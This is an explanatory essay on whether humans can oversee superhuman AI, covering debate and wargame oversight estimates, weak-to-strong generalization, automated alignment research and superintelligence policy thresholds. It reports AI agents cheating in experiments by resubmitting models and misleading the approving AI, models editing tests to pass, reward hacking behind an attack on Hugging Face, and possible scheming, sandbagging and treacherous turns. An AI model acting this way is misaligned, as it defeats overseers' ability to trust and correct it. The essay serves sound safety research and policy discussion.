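| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that a model has planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story that another model narrates | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in debate is right half the time, so 51.7% means that the judge learned almost nothing, even though it is much higher than the estimates for the other games. Random play almost never wins those games. The estimates fall further as the gap between the AI and its overseer grows.

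These figures are extrapolations, and nobody ran the chains. Acting out an escape in a game is also very different from actually escaping. Some of the details are more encouraging than the totals. In every game except Backdoor Code, the overseers' skill rose faster with general ability than their opponents' did. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at planting faults that worked, but no better at hiding them.

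Dividing the gap into steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. The next table applies the Elo formula to two imaginary games with a total gap of 400 points. An overseer beats an equally capable AI 99% of the time in the first game and 50% of the time in the second.

| Steps in the chain | Game that favours the overseer | Even game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 5.8% |
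| 4 | 93.2% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 88.2% | 0.03% |

In the even game, extra steps only add chances to fail, while in the other game a second step helps a little and ten steps do harm. So a chain of overseers can extend supervision that already works well between neighbouring models, but it cannot fix supervision that works badly. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but if one overseer passes on a blind spot to the next, the whole chain may miss the same fault.

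### Learning more than the teacher knows

A different approach is to accept that the overseer will make mistakes and hope that the AI learns what the overseer intended anyway. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels learns to perform better than the supervisor. This could work because the strong model may already know most of what it needs. An AI that has read every pharmacology textbook may only need the pharmacist's ratings to learn that she wants safe doses, and may then recognise unsafe ones that she would miss.

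Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 with OpenAI's models. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. The performance gap recovered is

(student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

where the student is the large model that learned from the small one's labels, and the ceiling is the copy that learned from correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap.

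When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks between the supervisor's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. This rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers when the labels disagreed. On chess puzzles, the stronger models recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors but over 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker. Training through a chain of intermediate models helped with chess, but only slightly with language tasks.

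Students did worst on reward modelling, where they recovered only about 10% of the gap and using a chain of models did not help. Reward modelling is the most relevant of the three tasks to safety because it involves learning which behaviour people want. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman AI without further work.

The experiment may also have been easier than the real problem. GPT-4 had read a lot of text by people who could do these tasks, whereas nobody has written anything showing how to judge the malaria plan. A future AI will probably also be very good at predicting people, so it might learn to predict what the ministry's reviewers would say, including their mistakes, instead of learning to judge whether the plan is safe. The students in the experiment copied some of their supervisors' errors, although larger students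 copied fewer.

Later work has improved the scores without removing these doubts. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that on an image-recognition task, the share of the gap recovered fell steadily as the gap widened. A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), attributes the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective, and adds that too much training makes the student copy the supervisor's mistakes.

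*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to predict which of the supervisor's labels are correct and train only on those. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained this way matched and sometimes beat students trained on true labels, and the gains grew over a chain of successive students. These results are far better than those from 2023. But the method presumably has to learn from cases where somebody knows the answer, and the ministry has no such cases.

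Even perfect labels would not be enough if the AI's work changed. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests weakly supervised reward models on kinds of preferences they had not trained on. With the best method, models trained on weak labels were only 0.23 points less accurate than models trained on true labels from the same training data. Much of the remaining shortfall came from the unfamiliar preferences, and true labels for the preferences used in training did not remove it. Better supervision of the dosing program might therefore do little to prepare an AI to work on malaria.

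High scores may not transfer to real products either. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between two small models, while a team of Claude agents recovered 97%. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results vanished in production.

### Is there only one attempt?

MIRI's argument about the "first critical try" depends on both the claim that the first serious failure would be fatal and the claim that many of the problems do not appear in weaker systems, where people could learn from them. Failure could also have been fatal on the first Moon landing, but NASA had already flown a mission that rehearsed nearly everything except the landing.

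MIRI gives several reasons to think that rehearsals will not work as well for AI. Some goals are harmless in a weak system but dangerous in one that can pursue them to extremes. For example, a weak system trying to minimise recorded malaria cases might improve clinics, while a powerful one might prevent doctors from recording cases. Developers also cannot foresee strategies that only a superhuman mind would think of. Finally, the first systems to show a dangerous behaviour tend to be bad at it, so observers conclude that the behaviour is not a concern.

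Others expect developers to learn from each generation of AI what they need for the next. Kenton and colleagues describe it as natural for developers to use each generation's model to judge the next. The capability gap that matters would then be between neighbouring generations, and it might stay small even as AI went far beyond people. Burns and colleagues also think researchers can make progress now by experimenting on existing models.

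This side can point to reward hacking, which is already common in models that nobody thinks could take over the world. Researchers can provoke it, measure it and compare remedies. The attack on Hugging Face also revealed a dangerous form of it while the damage was still repairable. But OpenAI had missed earlier signs, and developers can learn from weaker systems only if they notice what those systems are doing.

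Smooth progress would not settle the dispute, because consequences can change suddenly even when ability grows smoothly. This point is the most convincing part of MIRI's case. A prisoner who gets slightly stronger every day stays in his cell until the day he can bend the bars. The guards can learn a lot by watching him test the bars, but much less about what he will do outside. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" could happen in the same way, without any change in the AI's goals.

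The optimistic view also depends on having enough time between generations of AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that very rapid progress would leave no time for slow trial and error. If a new generation arrives every three months and it takes a year to discover a generation's flaws, developers will learn of them only when the fourth generation after it arrives.

In one respect, "first critical try" makes the problem sound too easy, because there would be a second and a third. Engels and colleagues give a formula for repeated attempts. If each has the same probability *p* of permanently losing control, people have an even chance of still being in control after

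ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − p)

attempts. That is about 7 generations of AI if *p* is 10%, and about 69 if it is 1%. With a constant risk, people lose control eventually. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves with each generation, the chance of never losing control is about 81%. So a great deal depends on whether developers really do learn from each generation, even if the first dangerous one goes well.

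To learn from a generation, they also have to know whether their last remedy worked. The pharmacist can tell whether the new version of the program still confuses pounds with kilograms. But if nobody can tell whether a new training method made the malaria plan safer or only more convincing, they may learn very little from another generation. The case for continuity therefore depends on people, or AIs they have good reason to trust, still being able to judge the work. The experiments so far support this for modest gaps on problems with checkable answers, but provide little evidence about other cases.

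Developers could gather better evidence without waiting for a dangerous system. They could choose their safety methods before training a new model, apply them unchanged, and publish how well they worked the first time. If methods from one generation usually worked on the next without adjustment, MIRI's claim about learning would look weaker, but its claim about consequences would remain.

### Problems that remain at either level

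Better oversight would do little about misuse. Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a misused AI may function exactly as designed. A biology AI that perfectly followed its user's intentions could help one user eradicate malaria and another make it deadlier.

Theft is also a problem at every level of AI capability. A trained model is a file, and anyone who copies it can run it without the developer's safeguards or retrain it for another purpose. A more capable model is a more valuable target, so it will attract more skilled thieves. But developers can limit who has access and watch for large transfers of data without understanding how the model thinks.

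The third problem is training that rewards the wrong behaviour. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that when programming exercises are even slightly misconfigured, AI systems often cheat, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass. An AI could get a bad dosing program approved this way without superhuman ability, and the remedy at any level of ability is to reward the result people actually want. But the pharmacist can discover the trick by opening the test file, whereas if training had rewarded the malaria AI for plans that reviewers found convincing, the ministry might not find out until the microbe was in the mosquitoes.

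## Can human-level AI be used to make superhuman AI safe?

A health ministry that cannot judge a superhuman AI's malaria plan needs safety methods that nobody has invented yet. One proposal is to have AI invent them. Developers would first build an AI researcher about as capable as a good human one, which people could still supervise. Many copies of it would then work out how to align a slightly more capable successor. That successor would help align the next system, and so on up to superintelligence.

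Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, set out this plan in 2022. He called the first such AI a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the business term for the simplest usable version of a product. Leike thought people might never solve alignment by themselves but might not need to, because recognising a good idea is often easier than having one. If an AI proposed a million ideas, people would only have to pick out the best. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that this applied to alignment research too and that the approach would probably work.

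The plan gives developers an easier goal than building superintelligence. Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that an aligned superintelligence could serve as the AI researcher, so building the researcher cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. It may be much easier, since the researcher only has to match the best human experts. People could also keep checking its work and would not have to hand over all responsibility for safety.

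The plan can succeed only if the AIs doing the research do not secretly work against the people using them, and if those people can tell good research from bad. The AIs must also finish before somebody builds an AI too capable for the methods they have found.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to carry out the plan, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the goal as a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which the company would then run on vast amounts of computing power. The team would train this researcher using AI to help judge its work, then search its behaviour and internal workings for problems. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

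OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) covers the same plan and its July 2027 deadline.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who said that it never got close to the promised computing power and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. One said OpenAI had never made clear how to count the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year for four years or almost nothing until the last year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that OpenAI said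 it was integrating the work more closely with its other research.

The team published the first experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, but ten months was too short to test the whole plan. The team's history is better evidence about whether a company will keep devoting chips to such work when it could use them for new products. When Leike left, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

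Work on the plan continued after the team ended. Leike now leads a group at Anthropic that studies how to align an automated alignment researcher. Fortune (2024) lists Jan Hendrik Kirchner among the researchers who left OpenAI later, and he then co-authored one of the main experiments on the subject, also at Anthropic.

### Why capability research may be easier to automate

Suppose an AI company uses human-level AIs as researchers and gives them two jobs. The first is to make training 20% cheaper. The AIs can try a method, measure the cost and try another. The second is to find out whether the next model will stay honest once it is powerful enough to seize control. Nobody can safely test this directly, so the AIs have to argue from indirect evidence, and people have to judge whether the argument is sound.

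Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they also have to ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments can settle many disagreements. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they often still disagree.

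There are many good ways to measure progress in capability research. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt describes how companies can train AI on small versions of this research, such as improving a tiny language model with eight chips. He thinks capability research is in some ways even better suited to AI than mathematics. Someone trying to double the speed of training can see when they are halfway there, whereas a mathematician may not know whether a proof is nearly finished. Separate improvements also tend to add up.

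Progress in some alignment research can also be measured, for example by how often a model lies in a standard test. Much of the rest is normal science, and Carlsmith thinks it often needs less computing power than capability research. But some alignment research is conceptual, including identifying dangers that have not appeared yet and deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a system is safe. Mistakes in this conceptual work can also do far more harm than mistakes in capability research. A company can try again if a new training method fails, but it may not get the chance if it wrongly concludes that a superintelligence is safe.

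Companies have commercial reasons to make AI good at work that is hard to measure, such as business strategy or cancer research, and what they learn might carry over to alignment. Carlsmith worries that these lessons could come too late. A company might automate capability research first because it is easier, and turn to the other fields only when its AI is already much more dangerous.

### An experiment with ten known problems

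*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do the work of researchers on ten kinds of misbehaviour that can already be measured, including agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, lying under pressure and leaking private information. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small, publicly available model by retraining it. Each attempt had about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the retrained model, and the agents shared their results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

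Each test was scored by how much of the gap to a perfect result the agents closed, so raising a model from 60% honest answers to 80% would score 0.5. The agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once. Their overall score was the geometric mean of the test scores, which is zero if even one test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

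The agents made progress on all ten problems. In every case their best method also improved the model on a test they had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the agents didn't eliminate the misbehaviour. In two runs meant to reduce the model's habit of agreeing with users, for instance, they closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

Twenty-eight human safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human's idea did not change how well the agents did. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The difference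 in cost may matter more, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the humans were paid $150.

Another experiment resembled the first step of Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version of Opus scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive given that Sonnet used only about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet was working directly to raise the audit score, which probably inflated the result. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a superintelligence would be much further ahead of its human-level overseers.

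Another AI read the records of all 1,601 attempts in the main experiments and found that agents had cheated in 39 of them. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it misled the AI that approved its plans. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating. However, the researchers warn that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

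### An experiment with two open questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that had no score to improve. The researchers found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published them. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, a subject close to alignment. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

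An agent running Opus 4.8 got each team's question, six days, $3,000 for running the model, and chips for experiments. At least one member of each original team then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents handled the engineering without help. They repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck. But they lacked judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data and, when these failed, concluded that no such method would work. Its reviewer compared this to proving a general rule from a few examples.

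Both agents could ask other AIs to review their drafts. Their own reviewing AI never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Two papers make a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, worked on the study, so readers may suspect that they expected this result. But the agents' mistakes were basic, and Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews for others to check. When they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

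### Why the results differ

The main agents in both studies ran on the same model, so the difference cannot come from one model being more capable.

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a known kind of misbehaviour | Answer an open research question |
| Feedback | A score after each attempt | Written reviews, mostly from AIs |
| Attempts | About 150 per problem | One paper per question |
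| Standard for success | Better than the original model | Good enough for a leading conference |
| Result | Success on all ten problems | Rejection of both papers |

The most likely explanation is that agents in the first study got quick feedback. An agent could try a bad idea, see its score within hours and move on, so it did not need good judgement about which ideas were promising. An agent in the second study had to decide for itself what would count as an answer and when to give up on an approach. Those decisions are also a large part of conceptual alignment research.

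The studies differed in feedback, but the second also set a higher standard and used more general software. A fairer comparison would keep Chen's ten problems but remove the tests, so that the agents had to work out how to measure each kind of misbehaviour before trying to reduce it.

The second study also offers some support for Leike's idea that judging research is easier than doing it, because the AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found. But both papers were bad, so an AI that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. Kirgis and colleagues would need to include some good papers to tell the difference.

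### Is the plan circular?

Aligning a superintelligence probably requires much difficult, original thinking. Critics object that people could hand that thinking to AI only if they already trusted it on questions they could not check, and that creating an AI that deserves this trust is most of the alignment problem.

Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's version of this worry. Yudkowsky said that people had watched him and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagree about alignment for ten years and still could not tell who was right, even though both were honest. He expected that judging between arguments from AIs that might be lying would be even harder.

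Carlsmith replies that people can build an AI that does physics without first making all of the AI's discoveries themselves, so they might also be able to build an AI that does conceptual alignment research without first doing much of that research. He would start with experimental work, which is easier to check, and have AI do a huge amount of it. Much of this work would go toward finding better ways to evaluate AI, which people could then use on the conceptual research.

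He suggests, for example, keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the AI's help, and specialists could tell them whether they had succeeded. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods helped people find them.

People can also judge work partly by who produced it. A detective may believe a detailed alibi because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing so much detail. That reasoning would fail if the suspect were a superintelligence, but it might work for an AI that was only as capable as a human expert, especially if researchers had studied its behaviour closely. They could train it on easy problems, see whether it stayed honest on harder ones they could still check, and use the results to predict its behaviour on problems they couldn't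 check.

Carlsmith's reply shows that the plan need not be circular, but not that it will work. An AI that behaves well on every problem people can check might still behave differently on problems they can't check. His string theory experiment also depends on specialists who know the right answer, and many conceptual questions about alignment have no such specialists.

AI systems that do alignment research could mislead people even if they are honest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that these systems' research could contain systematic mistakes that neither they nor their human colleagues notice. A company that knows it has not found a way to align its next model can decide not to build it, but it will go ahead if it has a convincing but mistaken safety assessment.

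Producing ideas with little effort could make this problem worse. Suppose human-level AIs propose 1,000 safety methods, of which 10 would work, and human reviewers approve 90% of the good methods and 5% of the bad ones. The reviewers will approve 9 good methods and about 50 bad ones, so an approved method has only about a 15% chance of working. If a second group of reviewers is equally accurate, makes unrelated mistakes, and also approves the method, the chance rises to about 77%. But if the second group is fooled by the same convincing errors as the first, its approval raises the chance very little.

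The task gets harder if the AIs doing the research are scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while working towards power for themselves. They could plant mistakes or hold back their best ideas. Carlsmith thinks that the first AIs able to do this research may not be schemers, and that people may be able to detect the scheming if they are. As a last resort, people could use scheming AIs only for work that can be checked very thoroughly, but he finds this frightening and thinks it should be temporary.

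### If the transition is fast

Leike recognised in 2022 that much of the daily work of alignment research resembles ordinary AI research. By the time AI can do alignment research, it will probably also be speeding up ordinary AI research.

If Greenblatt's forecast of four or five years' progress in one year is right, this could leave little time. If capability research became five times as fast but alignment research only twice as fast, after a year alignment research would be three years behind where it would have been had it kept pace. For alignment research to catch up at that speed, the company would have to stop capability research for 18 months.

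Some safety experiments are also hard to speed up, even with faster thinking. Chen and colleagues warn that misbehaviour more serious than their agents dealt with may appear only after an AI has been working on a task for days.

Greenblatt and Patel also debated whether the kind of reward hacking behind the attack on Hugging Face would lead superintelligences to join together and take over the world. On Greenblatt's timetable, if the automated researchers still cheated on their tests, developers would have only about a year to correct that before they faced far more capable AI.

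Carlsmith therefore does not see automated alignment research as a substitute for slowing down. It would reduce the extra time people needed, but he thinks trying to do it all during an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous. The company would also have to choose, perhaps every week, how many of its AI researchers and chips to divert from capability research while its competitors kept going.

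## Does it matter for policy which level is the target?

A company that moves chips from capability research to safety research may lose its lead to a competitor that doesn't. Many people who want more time for safety therefore look to governments, which can slow every company at once. But a law has to specify what companies must stop doing, and even people who fear the same level of superintelligence disagree about how far below it to set the limit.

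### Where to stop

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* targets superintelligence itself. It calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 71,000 people had signed by July 2026. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the first signatories. The institute's polling found 64% agreement and 5% support for the status quo, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

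The statement can attract such different people partly because it leaves so much open. Someone who wants human-level AI doctors as soon as possible can sign it. It also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how anyone would enforce the ban.

Enforcement is difficult because a government can't wait for a superintelligence to appear and then prohibit it. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, so they count centrifuges and measure uranium enrichment instead of waiting for a test explosion.

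MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt AI progress before human-level AI. Scher and colleagues mainly fear an AI that could permanently disempower humanity, and they think humanity could probably survive most AI catastrophes, including wars and engineered diseases. They would still stop that early because AI that can do AI research might produce superintelligence within months or a few years.

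The treaty would ban using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but could freely train models with fewer and keep using existing models. The limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so training a similar model in the same way would be illegal.

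The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10^15 useful operations a second, sixteen chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A small hidden collection would therefore be little use for illegal training, unless somebody combined many of them or found a much more efficient method. The treaty would restrict some AI research to prevent people from finding such a method.

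Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They thought their plan was technically sufficient in late 2025, though they admitted the political will did not exist. A year later, Anthropic's AI was doing about a quarter of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision. Present systems may be close to the point where MIRI wanted to stop.

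The physicist Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a different limit in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He reads the letters AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would prohibit systems that combine high levels of all three. AlphaFold would remain legal because it is narrow and does not act by itself. So would a self-driving car, which acts by itself but can only drive. The ban would cover a system that could carry out almost any project without supervision.

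Aguirre's line would allow superhuman tools for medicine or engineering while excluding most systems that could replace people or take power from them. But someone can easily make a general, capable chatbot autonomous by writing a program that keeps giving it instructions and access to tools. Aguirre therefore also proposed limits of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a system. By Karnofsky's estimate, the second limit is high enough to run a million copies of a human-level system, so it would do more to restrain one very large system than many human-level ones.

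### Writing "superhuman" into law

Whether a ban on superintelligence covers human-level AI can depend on one word in its definition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill for such a ban in September 2026. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes them as defining superintelligence partly as AI that "exceeds" human cognitive performance across most domains. But their own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks.

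The word "match" extends the ban to human-level AI. The ban might cover GPT-6 Astra, since a system could match humans on a broad range of tasks without being able to do laundry or read neon signs. Whether it does would matter a great deal to OpenAI, because under the summary a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

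A criminal law must make clear in advance what it forbids, and American courts can strike down one that is too vague. If an engineer asked her company's lawyer whether she may train a new model, the lawyer would need to know which people the model would be compared with, on which tasks, and who would run the tests. The result can depend heavily on the software around the model, as Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. The bill also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. This would stop a company from evading the law by using weak software, but a court would have to decide what counts as easy. And the engineer would get the test results only after training the model, when she might already have committed the crime.

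The bill's definition also includes AI capable of disempowering humanity. This criterion describes the danger more directly and avoids the question of which humans to compare the AI with. But nobody can safely test whether an AI meets it, so a prosecutor would have to rely on predictions about what the AI could do.

Vague standards can still be useful. Negligence laws don't specify in numbers how careful a driver must be, and courts have worked out the details over many cases. Courts might not have that chance with superintelligence, because the first case could kill everyone.

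The bill's temporary pause has a clearer trigger. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until the new agency had rules for reviewing them. Landes also reports that both versions of the bill were still in committee after the November midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its new members take their seats in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

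### What companies and laws use instead

AI companies mostly set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI's policy on such abilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Roughly, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, regardless of its other abilities.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months.

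These tests matter whichever level of AI worries people most. Large numbers of human-level AI researchers might pass them, and if they did, vastly superhuman AI might soon follow. But a company can measure a lasting speed-up only after it has begun. The company also sets its own thresholds and can change them when they become inconvenient.

Laws tend to use computing power to decide which models to regulate, because a developer can estimate it before training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

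A company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its AI is. California's revenue threshold mainly spares small companies the cost of complying. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, said in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. A company that sells nothing until it has built one could avoid the state's heavier duties while openly working on what could be the most dangerous kind of AI.

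| Rule or proposal | Training operations | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty, lower limit | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI's treaty, upper limit | 10^24 | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Safety duties |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 | Pause until the new agency has rules |
| California's law | 10^26 | Safety duties, heavier for large companies |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10^27 | Ban |

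MIRI and Aguirre both want to prevent superintelligence, but the computing-power thresholds for their bans differ by a factor of a thousand. This is partly because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model needs. Algorithms also keep improving. If software efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about six years, or in three years if efficiency improves tenfold a year. A threshold therefore allows more capable models every year unless regulators keep lowering it or, as MIRI proposes, restrict research.

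### "Super intelligence" in official documents

In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they would have written "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which gives the new term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing law. That covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, so a program that recommends films counts as a super intelligence under the order.

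Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence" the day before Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban it. He does oppose their proposed pause, but he was using the word to mean AI in general. This is confusing because the term already had a technical meaning, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on the same day as the order, also concerns present systems. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it too. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments, which don't define superintelligence or depend on reaching it. Each company agreed to:

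- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator
- appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results

The monitoring covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and companies must ensure that models don't get into technical systems in unintended ways. That is much closer to the attack on Hugging Face than to an AI takeover. But monitoring and outside checks would also be useful for more capable systems, if they still worked on those systems.

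The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed in early December to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can't tell how demanding the audits will be until the companies publish those standards.

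The US and China announced a dialogue in September, and the passages from their announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also don't define a level of AI ability. The American announcement refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one to an "AI Dialogue", although the White House claimed, in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), that the two leaders had agreed on the American term. Otherwise, the two announcements describe nearly the same thing: talks about risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents.

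The November plans were also broad. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted the dialogue to cover best practices for testing advanced models and ways to keep human judgement in control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that when Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for the countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Three days earlier, the US had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China had objected. The two governments were still far from the shared inspections that MIRI's treaty would require.

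The official definition could change. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new one but didn't require the proposal to be published, and only Congress can put it into law. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, will make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) notes that a binding rule could face a legal challenge on free-speech grounds. If "super intelligence" became the legal name for all AI, anyone drafting a ban on systems far above human level would need another word for them.

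### Present harms and central control

One objection to making superintelligence the target is that it distracts people from harms already happening. In 2023 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made this objection to an open letter calling for a pause on training the largest models. They argued that talk of powerful future minds obscured what companies were doing at the time, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power.

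Questions about a hypothetical superintelligence could take up lawmakers' limited time, and a company might prefer them to questions about its pay and its use of copyrighted books. But discussing existential risk doesn't seem to distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

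These experiments measured public concern, not how legislators spend their time or grant-makers spend their money. Local politics in 2026 also suggests that people notice immediate problems. Landes cites a count of about 45 ballot measures on data centres during the midterms, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

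The objection about central control is harder to answer. Under MIRI's treaty, the US and China would at first be the only members of the governing council. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to AI chips, and governments would decide what some researchers may study. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that trying to restrict AI to a few actors concentrates power and leaves society less able to cope when something goes wrong.

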